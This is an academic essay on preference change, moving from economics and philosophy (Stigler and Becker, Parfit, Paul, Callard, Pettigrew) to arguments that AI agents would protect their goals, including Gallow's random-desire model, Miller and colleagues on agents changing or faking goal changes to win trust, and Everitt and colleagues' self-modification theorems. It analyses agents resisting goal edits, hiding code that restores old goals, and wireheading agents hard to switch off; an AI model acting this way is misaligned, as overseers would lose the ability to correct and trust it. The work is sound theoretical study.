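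The editor of the *American Economic Review*, which published the paper, had raised a related worry in April 1976, writing to Stigler and Becker that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to generate refutable hypotheses. In the published version, they call their hypothesis "trivial" because it is only a call for economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible, though they also call it a demanding challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the functions by which households turn goods into what they ultimately want are also very difficult to determine. So if a listener's hours do not rise as predicted, a defender can usually revise the account of her skill and leave U unchanged.

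*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* separates three things that might change when preferences do: a person's information, her prior beliefs and her fundamental desires. Stigler and Becker's method guards against assuming too quickly that fundamental desires have changed, but it is less convincing as a claim about what happens inside people. Heroin acts directly on the brain, and if desires are brain states, it would be surprising if the drug altered the supply of euphoria without changing any desire.

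### A test with coffee and tea

The dispute has more substance if we ask what an agent does now about a change it foresees. Suppose two coffee drinkers each expect to prefer tea next year and can pay to prevent the change. For each drinker, let d₀ and d₁ be the drinks she has this year and next, and let ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ be the drinks she likes best in each year. Let m be the amount she spends on interfering with the change, and let I(…) equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

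The first drinker wants to have what she then likes. At both dates she ranks whole histories by

U(h) = I(d₀ = ℓ₀) + I(d₁ = ℓ₁) − m.

If she lets her taste change and drinks tea next year, she gets 2. If she pays m to keep liking coffee, she gets 2 − m, so she will pay nothing. If tea is also cheaper, and the saving is worth 0.1 to her, she gets 2.1 from the change and welcomes it.

The second drinker wants coffee. This year she ranks histories by U₀ and next year by U₁:

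U₀(h) = I(d₀ = coffee) + I(d₁ = coffee) − m

U₁(h) = I(d₀ = tea) + I(d₁ = tea) − m

She expects her later self to choose by U₁ and drink tea, which is worth only 1 by U₀. Preventing the change is worth 2 − m, so she will pay up to 1 to prevent it. The two women behave differently only when one of them can act on the forecast. Otherwise, both drink coffee this year and tea next year.

The second drinker can also work against herself. Suppose she pays 0.5 now for a standing order of coffee, and next year pays another 0.5 to cancel it. She still drinks tea, but is poorer by 1. Both U₀ and U₁ assign this history 0, whereas each would have assigned 1 if she had done nothing. People who discount the future inconsistently can work against themselves in the same way.

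The test works only if one describes outcomes without mentioning the agent's choices. Otherwise a 0/1 function will fit the second drinker's payments as easily as it fits any other behavior. One also has to set aside ordinary side effects, since even the first drinker might resist the change if she had just bought an espresso machine.

Being like the second drinker seems silly when the preference is about food. Pettigrew once told his brother, who hated broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating something he hated. The joke works because the brother should care about enjoying his dinner, and in two months he might enjoy broccoli. The same reasoning doesn't seem silly when someone refuses a job that would make her indifferent to cruelty because she would then stop opposing it.

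A defender of a fixed utility function can extend the first drinker's function from food to everything, so that a person always wants to have what she endorses at the time, and only what she endorses changes. Pettigrew raises two problems for this view. The first concerns a novelist who, while writing, longs to have finished a book, but knows that she will stop caring about it once it is done. She never has what she wants at the time, so under this function she should not write the book. Yet working towards something one values does not seem irrational, even if one will later stop valuing it.

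The second problem involves Aneri, who is choosing between two careers. Work as a conservation officer suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would gradually make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Under the extended function, she should join the police. She should also accept any other change of values, however drastic, if the new values were slightly easier to satisfy, so someone who followed the function would not be committed to anything in particular.

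### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as merely the later self of the man she made the promise to.

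The young man behaves like the second coffee drinker. He wants the peasants to have the land whatever he later thinks, and he makes a sacrifice to prevent a future utility function from determining his actions. The case therefore supports giving priority to present utilities, at least for ideals.

In middle age the husband does change his mind, and he asks his wife to release him. Most people believe that a person of sound mind can always waive a promise made to him. They make exceptions for addicts and for Ulysses at the mast, but the husband's judgement is clear. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists. This fits his view of a person as a succession of selves whose psychological connections vary in strength.

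This defence of the promise undermines the plan it was meant to protect. If the middle-aged man cannot release the wife from her promise because he is someone else, then it is also someone else who inherits the estates. The young man then has little more right to give them away than to give away a stranger's house. Parfit finds it plausible that people who make promises can bind only their present selves. The wife's promise may still hold, since she made it and has not changed, but the young man's authority over his older self's property is much harder to defend. He can still argue that giving the land away is right, but that argument is about land reform and would be equally good if his older self made it.

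### Paul on experiences that change the judge

The young Russian knows what he is afraid of becoming, but L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with people who do not know what they will become. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences. Tasting a durian for the first time teaches people what it tastes like but does not change their core preferences. Paul argues that having a first child is transformative in both ways.

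Expected utility theory requires a prospective parent to assign a utility to life with a child. Paul thinks the parent cannot do this reliably, because she cannot imagine what that life would be like from the inside, and statistics about other parents are too coarse to show how she will find it. She cannot settle the decision with her present utilities, which lack the value that matters most, or with her future utilities, which she doesn't know. Paul proposes that the prospective parent instead ask whether she wants to *discover* what it is like to be a parent and who she would become.

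Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied to Paul in 2015 that people can know how good or bad an experience would be without knowing what it is like. For example, someone who has never had surgery without an anaesthetic can be confident that it would be terrible. Mathony and Messerli later compared studies and found that people mispredicted their future happiness about equally badly whether or not the experience was transformative. Together, the argument and the finding greatly weaken Paul's claim that transformative choices are unusually hard to forecast.

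They leave open whose preferences the forecast should serve. Suppose a government nudges people towards parenthood, without forcing anyone, and then asks whether they approve. Discussing a worry that Paul raised with Cass Sunstein, Pettigrew points out that these people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. The same goes for contented parents whom a hesitant couple might consult. The parents can accurately report that they are glad, but the couple can still wonder whether that gladness should count.

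### Callard on learning to value something

Paul's prospective parent has to jump from one set of values to another. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people often change their values gradually and on purpose. For example, a student might take a class in classical music. She finds symphonies dull but suspects that they contain something worth loving, so she keeps listening, and sometimes bribes herself with chocolate to finish a movement. Callard holds that the student acts on a reason she recognises as incomplete, because she will grasp it properly only once she has come to love the music.

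Stigler and Becker would say that the same student is building up skill in order to produce appreciation, which has been in her utility function all along. Callard thinks most of the student's task is working out what to put in that function. The two accounts differ on what she wants at the outset, but the coffee test cannot separate them, because on either one she gladly gives something up to bring the change about. If Callard is right, the student should not decide by her present utilities as they stand, because she already regards them as an inadequate guide.

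One could reply that the student has a fixed preference about her preferences, which is to be someone who loves music. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested something close to this for major life decisions. Pettigrew objects that such higher-order preferences often change together with the lower-order ones. A person who prefers to be childless may be glad to have that preference, and after having a child may be just as glad to have a parent's preferences. The question of which preferences to follow then arises again for the higher-order preferences.

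Callard's account makes it hard to distinguish growth from corruption. A recruit to a cult may also sense that he understands its teaching only dimly, work hard to understand it better, and later see his doubts as blindness. Neither his old utilities nor his new ones provide an impartial standard for judging the process. Callard can answer that music really is valuable and the cult's teaching is not. But then the music student's efforts are justified by the value of music rather than by her sense that her reason for pursuing it is incomplete.

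### Pettigrew on averaging over selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice that may change her values think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. In his theory, she combines her present probabilities with a weighted average of her past, present and future selves' utilities.

Consider Aneri again, and leave her past selves out. Suppose that she now gives conservation work a utility of 6 and police work 3, and that after joining the police she would give police work 7. If she stays in conservation, her values and its utility will not change. Let α be the weight of her present self and 1 − α the weight of her future self. Conservation then scores 6 whatever α is, and police work scores

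3α + 7(1 − α) = 7 − 4α.

She should join the police only if α is below one quarter. She should choose conservation if her present self has all the weight, and join the police if the self who will do the job has all the weight. The extended version of the first coffee drinker's function gave the latter result too.

These sums assume that utilities can be compared across selves, which is a serious weakness. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so the future police officer's utility for police work could just as well be 14 instead of 7. Police work would then score 14 − 11α, and Aneri should join whenever α is below about 0.73, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The rule therefore needs a common scale for different selves, as Pettigrew recognises, and such a scale cannot be derived from each self's choices taken separately.

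The advice can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Suppose a woman gives adopting a child a utility of 2 and not adopting 1. The child is equally likely to be quiet or lively. Living with either kind will make her long for the other before she has worked out which she has. Her later self will give the child's actual temperament −10 and the other 14. Since she will think the two equally likely, she will still rate adoption at (−10 + 14)/2 = 2, so adopting wins if the outcomes are only "adopt" and "don't adopt". But if the outcomes specify the child's temperament, her later self gives −10 to whichever one actually happens. Weighting her present and later utilities equally then gives adoption a score of (2 − 10)/2 = −4, and not adopting wins.

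Pettigrew illustrates the problem with a longer story in which a parent slowly learns a child's temperament. The calculation mistakenly gives a probability of one sixth to each of two histories in which the parent becomes certain of the wrong answer. With probabilities that match the parent's stated beliefs, the two levels of description agree. The general problem remains, as the example of the quiet or lively child shows. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in so much detail that adding more would not change any self's utilities. The woman would then decide against adopting. To follow this advice in practice, she would have to list everything that any of her possible selves might ever care about.

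Pettigrew credits a simpler challenge to Sarah Moss: a person's present utilities already include however much she cares about her other selves, so adding an average seems unnecessary. Pettigrew accepts this for constructivists, who treat utilities only as representations of preferences. As a realist about utilities, however, Pettigrew distinguishes a person's local utilities, which reflect what she values at a given time, from the decision-making utilities she should act on.

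This distinction allows both sides of the original dispute to be partly right. If Aneri gives all her selves equal weight, her local utilities change over her life while her decision-making utilities stay the same. If she always gives extra weight to the self who is deciding, her decision-making utilities change whenever she does. Like the second coffee drinker, she may then have reason to pay now to limit what her later selves can do.

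## The argument that a rational agent will keep its goals

A woman who wants to be drinking coffee next year, even if she no longer likes it by then, has a reason to stop her tastes from changing. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI system would have a similar reason to protect its utility function. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that the word misleadingly suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. Bostrom instead uses the term goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present terminal goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them.

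Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated the idea by supposing that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he expects that more people would die if he took it. He might be perfectly content afterwards, but that doesn't count in the pill's favour, because when he makes the decision he cares about deaths, not about having desires that are easy to satisfy. As *Preference stability* points out, the same reasoning applies to a machine that always does whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips. By default it will not make itself stop wanting paperclips, because fewer paperclips would then exist.

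The argument has four premises:

1. What an agent does in the future depends on the goals it has then.
2. The agent foresees this.
3. It judges possible futures by its present goals.
4. It has no overriding desire about what its own goals should be.

If all four hold, and the agent can keep its goals without giving up anything else it wants, it will prefer to keep them. This last condition matters a great deal because other agents may reward or punish an agent for what it wants.

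### Twenty paperclips or ten

Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and makes 10 a day. At the end of the first day, an engineer offers to make it want thumbtacks instead. Refusing would leave 20 paperclips after two days, while accepting would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks. The machine's present utility function counts only paperclips, so it refuses. It would give up almost 10 paperclips to stop the engineer. But if the engineer makes the change anyway, the machine will resist just as hard when someone tries to reverse it, because it will then value only thumbtacks.

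Each premise affects the result. If a timer controlled the machine's output regardless of its goal, the swap would not reduce the number of paperclips. A machine that planned only to the end of the current day would compare 10 with 10 and let the engineer go ahead. A machine that scored each day by the goal it would have on that day would count 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks as 20. It would be indifferent to the swap, and would welcome it if thumbtacks were slightly quicker to make. The theorems on self-modifying agents depend largely on how the agent scores the future. If the machine valued coming to want thumbtacks as much as 15 paperclips, the swap would be worth 25 to it. Whether it would be irrational for the machine to abandon paperclips is a separate question, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that it would not.

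An agent that satisfies the premises should still accept a sizeable risk of losing its goal if the benefit is large enough. Suppose an upgrade would raise the machine's output on the second day to 20 paperclips, but has a probability q of scrambling its code so that it makes thumbtacks instead. With the upgrade, the expected total is 10 + 20(1 − q) paperclips, which is more than the 20 it would make without the upgrade as long as q is below one half.

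Bostrom restricts the argument to terminal goals. The machine should still switch from steel wire to copper if copper turns out to be cheaper. However, an agent can object to gaining a terminal goal as much as to losing one. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot that wants only to win games of chess. It would resist an engineer who tried to make it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

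Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping goals intact may be even more fundamental than survival. If a program designed to make paperclips has copied itself, destroying one copy does little harm to that goal as long as another carries on, but changing the goal of every copy would leave none of them trying to make paperclips. Omohundro adds that each copy would usually still protect itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

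Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, also expects such agents to make their goals explicit. Designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. But a system that can reason about its own future will realise that its later versions will also want to make changes, and that those changes will serve its present goals only if it has stated them clearly. It therefore has a reason to write its goals down as a utility function and to protect that function from chance mutations and malicious suggestions, which might, for example, make an agent that loves books want to burn them.

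The four premises require only that the agent represent what it wants well enough to compare two futures. It doesn't need a single stored utility function, but an as-if utility function is not enough. If the paperclip machine accepted the engineer's offer, an observer could fit a function to that choice too, one that assigns 1 to accepting and 0 to anything else. So if the machine's utility function is merely as-if, the argument gives no basis for predicting what the machine will do.

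### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Omohundro and Bostrom think that agents with a very wide range of goals have a reason to preserve them, but the example of a single paperclip machine cannot establish this. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the claim with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random.

Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but most people sensibly don't try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Similarly, an intact goal is useful to the paperclip machine, but the machine should not use up 11 paperclips protecting a goal that will yield only 10 more. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a related gap in Bostrom's argument that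 almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire vast resources. That argument relies on the idea that an action can "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither account of promotion in the philosophical literature yields Bostrom's conclusion. Gallow avoids this dispute by comparing expected utilities, though this requires specifying exactly which decision Sia faces.

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a number D(W) for each way W the world might turn out. These numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall above that value by a given amount as below it. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either act, with no bias towards survival, wealth or anything else.

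A choice in two stages is different. Sia first decides whether to keep or change her desires, and then picks one of two prizes, *a* or *b*. If she changes her desires, her new ones will make her pick *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. Half the time she prefers *b*, and she should then keep her desires, because changing them would get her *a*. The other half she prefers *a* and will get it either way. So she sometimes has a reason to keep her desires but never a reason to change them.

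Gallow then allows Sia to care about whether her desires change, so that getting *a* with new desires may be better or worse for her than getting *a* with the old ones. If she keeps her desires, she will pick whichever prize she likes better. She should therefore change them only if

D(change, *a*) > max{D(keep, *a*), D(keep, *b*)}.

Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If the three values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the probability is exactly two thirds. Ties then have a probability of zero, so each value has a one-third chance of being the largest, and two of the three belong to keeping her desires.

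The advantage comes from being able to choose later. If Sia keeps her desires, she gets the better of two draws. If she changes them, an agent with other tastes will choose for her, so she gets only one draw. The chance that she keeps her desires rises to 10/11 with ten prizes and falls to one half with only one. It is also one half if Sia can bind her later self to take either prize, whatever that self wants, because both options then give her the better of two draws. Random desires favour goal preservation here only because Sia's future choices depend on her future goals, as the first premise requires.

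A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that agents with most random goals would start by gaining technology and resources, which would give them more control later. Gallow replied that more plans do begin by gaining power, but such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. The commenter answered that when a choice has several stages, Gallow's result that any two acts are equally likely to be better applies only to whole plans. Any particular plan that begins with improving technology may be no more likely to be best than any particular plan that doesn't, yet almost all of the best plans could begin that way. Sia's choice about her desires shows that this is possible. Each of her two plans for keeping them has an even chance of being better than the plan of changing them, but there is a two-thirds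 chance that the best of the three begins with keeping them.

The two-thirds figure depends on strong assumptions. Gallow's conditions let some of the numbers vary more widely than others, so the chance of keeping can be anywhere between one half and three quarters. If the value of the changed future varies far more than the other two, it will be the largest nearly half the time, roughly whenever it is above average. If it hardly varies, it will be the largest only when both of the others are below average, which happens a quarter of the time.

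The assumption that the values are independent is also odd for many agents. Under it, we can't predict how much Sia would like *a* with new desires from how much she likes it with her old ones, whereas the paperclip machine values ten paperclips equally whatever it wants when they appear. Suppose that Sia cares mainly about the prize and only very slightly about whether her desires change. Half the time she prefers *b* and keeps her desires. When she prefers *a*, she chooses by her slight preference about change, which is equally likely to favor keeping her desires or changing them. Her chance of keeping her desires is then three quarters.

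Gallow assigns probabilities to desires but not to decisions, so the result doesn't show how often real agents would face a choice like this one. Engineers also don't pick an AI system's goals at random. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument and notes that training a system for a task may well make it likelier to want to do that task. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite Gallow's work, consider the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments still under investigation. The model supports a tendency toward goal preservation and explains where it comes from, but it doesn't support the claim that almost every agent would guard its goals in almost every situation. Even in this simple choice, a third of the randomly drawn agents would give theirs up.

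### When the best way to serve a goal is to change it

Gallow describes a decision in which Sia should change her goal in order to achieve it. Her only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. If she has time for ten presses, she will alternate and press the left button five times. She could keep her present goal by pressing only the right button, but then she would never press the left one.

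All four premises are true of Sia, and she still loses something when her goal changes, since with stable desires she could press the left button ten times. If she could disconnect the mechanism that alters her desires without giving up much, she should. So she has a reason to preserve her goal, but as things stand she could do so only by never pressing the left button.

Other exceptions arise when the fourth premise is false. Omohundro imagines an agent whose utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero. Its best option is to overwrite that function. Omohundro considers this an obscure design that nobody is likely to want, but Bostrom gives a more familiar case, an agent whose terminal goal is to become someone motivated by compassion. A person who doesn't much like children may also decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. Bostrom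 suggests that such a person may value becoming someone who cares in this way, or may value the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring the new goal with them. People also let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what they are, and someone who is unsure of what she wants has less reason to protect her current best guess.

Omohundro and Bostrom both make another exception because an explicit utility function takes up storage. Suppose the paperclip machine stores detailed instructions for valuing gold paperclips, using wire that could have made one paperclip. If there is one chance in a thousand that the instructions will matter, and 100 paperclips would then be at stake, their expected value is 100/1,000 = 0.1 of a paperclip, so the machine should delete them. This exception applies only to a utility function that is physically part of the agent, since an observer's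 summary of the machine's choices takes up none of the machine's memory.

In one apparent exception, the agent's goal does not change. A chess robot might store its number of wins in an internal register and discover that it can raise the number without playing. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a robot that does this was pursuing a high number in the register, with chess wins only as a means, and that its designers were wrong about its goal.

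### Changing a goal to win trust

On LessWrong, erratio asked whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take a pill that would make murder seem acceptable and leave his other values alone. Even if only Gandhi could kill a researcher who was about to complete a disastrous AI, that would be a poor reason to take the pill. If he wants as few deaths as possible, he can kill the researcher without it, and if he wants never to kill anyone, he should refuse it. The pill helps only if he wants to prevent the deaths but cannot bring himself to kill.

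An agent with full control over its actions would not have this problem. It could keep its utility function and still act as it would have under the new one. It therefore seems to have no reason to change its goals to get better results, unless other agents respond to what it wants as well as what it does.

Omohundro gives several cases of this kind. An agent that visibly values revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent's other goals, may deter attackers and so never have to retaliate. Omohundro credits this idea to Carl Shulman. A very poor system might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. A system that has lost a war might accept new goals that preserve part of its old ones to avoid destruction. In the two-day example, suppose that the owner will scrap the paperclip machine after the first day unless it comes to value thumbtacks enough to spend half its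 time on them. Accepting the change yields 10 + 5 = 15 paperclips, and refusing it yields 10.

Miller and colleagues develop these cases into a general account. They think that three conditions explain most of the cases in which an artificial agent would want to change its utility function:

- The agent expects to do better, by its present utility function, if it makes the change.
- It cares about how other agents will treat it.
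- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The last condition is needed because other agents cannot respond to a change they don't know about. An agent might show them its code, or a group of agents might submit their code to a program that reports their utility functions and nothing else. An agent's actions may also reveal its goals, as people's often do. An agent powerful enough to ignore all the others would not meet the second condition and would probably keep its goals.

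### A prisoner's dilemma with a visible utility function

A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how an agent can gain by changing its goals. In the standard game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In this version, one player wants only paperclips and the other wants only thumbtacks. The thumbtack maker moves first, and the paperclip maker sees that move before making its own.

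| | Clip maker cooperates | Clip maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tack maker cooperates | 3 clips, 3 tacks | 5 clips, 0 tacks |
| Tack maker defects | 0 clips, 5 tacks | 1 clip, 1 tack |

With its original utility function, the clip maker will defect whatever the tack maker does, since it gets 5 clips instead of 3 if the tack maker cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the tack maker defects. The tack maker foresees this and defects too, because 1 tack is better than none, so the clip maker ends up with 1 clip. The clip maker would be willing to promise to cooperate in return, but once the tack maker had cooperated, it would do better to break the promise.

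Now suppose that before the game the clip maker visibly changes its utility function to

U′ = clips + 3 if both players cooperate.

If the tack maker cooperates, the clip maker now gets 3 + 3 = 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the tack maker defects, the clip maker still prefers 1 to 0 and defects. The tack maker can therefore expect 3 tacks from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The clip maker gets 3 clips, which means that by its original utility function it has gained 2 clips by coming to value something other than clips.

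The third premise of the argument for goal preservation still holds, since the clip maker changes its goal because it judges that doing so serves its present goal. But the change also affects the tack maker's actions, so the assumption that it affects only the clip maker's own later actions is false.

The order of play matters, because if the players moved at the same time, the tack maker would still get more by defecting, and the clip maker's new values would bring it no extra clips. If both players added 3 to the value they place on mutual cooperation, each would cooperate if it expected the other to cooperate, since 6 is more than 5, and defect if it expected the other to defect. Miller and colleagues imagine a similar game in which agents signal through their utility functions that they will cooperate, provided the other sends the same signal.

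The tack maker also has to believe that the change is real. If it assigns this probability q and expects an unchanged clip maker to defect, it expects 3q tacks from cooperating and will cooperate only if q is above one third. The clip maker would get 5 clips instead of 3 by faking the change, so the tack maker has good reason to be suspicious. Miller and colleagues expect agents in this position to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and to provide such evidence by making their own code easier to read. An agent might also really change its goals but hide a routine in its code that later restores the old ones. After the change, the agent would not want its old goals back and would have to use resources to search for the routine, which makes the change less worthwhile.

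An agent may have less drastic ways to win trust than changing its goals. A deposit of 3 clips that the clip maker loses if it answers cooperation with defection would work as well as U′, since defecting would then earn it 5 − 3 = 2 clips, while cooperating would earn it 3. In repeated dealings, a good reputation may be enough. But Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to rewrite one's goals weakens reputation as a guarantee. An agent that has broken its word can make itself value honesty and win back its partners' trust, so it loses less by cheating.

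Changing one's values can also backfire. When two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree, one that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 can expect to get $80, but two such agents get nothing. A commitment to honesty can also hurt an agent. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. Suppose the defender loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. A defender known to be incapable of lying will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the defender loses 5 on average. A defender that everyone knows might lie is raided every time and loses 2.

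### One change after another

An agent that accepts one change of goals for good reasons may later accept another that ruins its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and, to make it binding, both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. If war would leave 40 of each object, and giving in would leave no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, then with half the weight on each, war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 50, so both allies give in. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it agreed to both changes.

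It could have protected itself by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. The former thumbtack maximiser has a similar worry, since an ally is of little use if the next change can easily erase its fondness for thumbtacks. Each partner therefore wants a say in how the other may change. The more firmly an agent protects its original goal, the harder it may be to persuade a partner that its new goal will last.

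Competition could push this much further. Miller and colleagues consider many agents with the same technology, all barely surviving, that meet in pairs every day to play a game like the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets more resources from the game if it gives a larger share p of its utility function to values that make others treat it well. Any agent with a lower p than its rivals soon dies, so p rises towards 1 and the share left for the original goals shrinks to almost nothing. A paperclip maximiser would probably never lose all interest in paperclips, because it would have accepted only changes that it expected to produce more paperclips than refusing them. The agents could all keep more of their original goals if they agreed on an upper limit for p, but each would gain by exceeding the limit in a way that only the neighbour it wanted to impress could see.

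## Three ways of valuing the future and what each does to self-modification

An agent with no others around it cannot gain trust by changing its goals, so whether it would accept such a change depends only on how it values its own future, as with the paperclip machine. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter formally modeled this dependence in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and proved three theorems about it. Their agents differ in whether they evaluate the future by their present utility function or by later ones, and in whether they foresee that a modified agent will act differently.

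### Actions that rewrite the agent

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which is whatever it observes next. Part of the action, wₜ, affects the outside world. The other symbols are:

- hₜ, the history of world actions and percepts up to and including step t.
- ρ, the agent's belief, which gives the probability of each possible percept after any history and action. Every percept has a probability above zero.
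- uₜ, the agent's utility function at step t, which gives each history a number from 0 to 1.
- πₜ, the agent's policy at step t.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. A utility that arrives k steps from now counts γᵏ times as much as one that arrives now.

An agent that scores 1 at every step forever gets a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no agent can get more.

The rest of the action changes the agent. In the policy modification version of the model, aₜ = (wₜ, πₜ₊₁), so the agent acts on the world and picks the policy it will follow at the next step. In the utility modification version, aₜ = (wₜ, uₜ₊₁), and the agent's next policy is the best one under the utility function it has picked. An agent stays unchanged by picking the policy or utility function it already has.

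Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make almost any modification at any step. The agent chooses from a list of named policies, such as all those a computer program can express. It cannot choose from all possible policies because a policy assigns an action to every history, and actions now include the choice of a policy, so there are always more policies than actions.

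Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because an agent can learn without changing its policy. A chess player who tries a new opening after ten defeats may be following a single policy that includes this change.

### The chess program's three answers

The three kinds of agent maximise different sums:

Hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]

Ignorant: E[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

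Realistic: E′[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

E averages over possible futures, assuming that the agent's present policy will choose all its later actions even if the agent modifies itself along the way. E′ averages over them assuming that each later action will come from the policy the agent has by then. In the hedonistic sum, the utility function changes from term to term, and the function the agent picks at step t applies to step t itself.

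Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which is its utility. Because of a bug, the program can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, that the program averages 0.6 a step if it keeps playing, and that it can issue the command along with an ordinary move. After the rewrite, every move will have the same utility under the new function, so in later steps the program will average only 0.1 by its original one.

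Playing on is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 to all three agents. The rewrite is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to the hedonistic agent. The ignorant agent assumes it will play just as well afterwards and judges the games by its present utility function, so it also values the rewrite at 6. The realistic agent expects 0.6 now and 0.1 in every later step, for a total of 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5.

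| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Playing on | Rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later utility functions | Its present policy | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will then have | 6 | 1.5 | Plays on |

"Ignorant" describes how the agent calculates values, not what it knows. An agent could have an accurate model of what the command does and still be ignorant in this sense if it leaves that part of the model out of the calculation.

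Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic answer. Whatever its history, a hedonistic agent acts optimally by adopting the utility function that is always 1, regardless of which world actions it takes. This policy scores 1 at every step and so reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The same holds for an agent that scores the future by later utility functions but does foresee its changed behaviour, because a function that is always 1 gives good and bad moves the same score. Foresight alone therefore doesn't protect a goal. After the rewrite, the agent may not care whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, and people may find it hard to stop.

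Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step, provided that its utility function and all the policies it can choose respond only to events in the world. The modification doesn't affect the calculation because the agent assumes that its present policy will choose the later actions, its belief gives the same percepts in both cases, and its utility function scores the same world histories. An ignorant agent therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

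### What the realistic agent preserves

Write Q₁(h, a) for the realistic value, by the original utility function u₁, of taking action a after history h. Theorem 16 is that if the agent's first policy π₁ maximises realistic value, then

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that the agent actually reaches. Whatever policies the agent has adopted by step t, its next action is as good by its original utility function as the one its first policy would have chosen.

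The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent's current policy acts optimally by u₁, and the agent is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. It could instead take the same world action and choose π₁ as the successor. It would then do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. Because that percept has positive probability, choosing π₁ has a strictly higher expected value, so an agent that acts optimally will reject the worse successor. The policy at the next step therefore acts optimally too, and the same argument applies to each later step.

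Suppose the chess program evaluates a policy that blunders if the opponent makes one unusual reply. The reply has a probability of 1%, and the blunder reduces the reward by 0.5. Adopting the policy would lower the program's expected utility by 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0045. A perfect maximiser will reject the policy even though this loss is very small.

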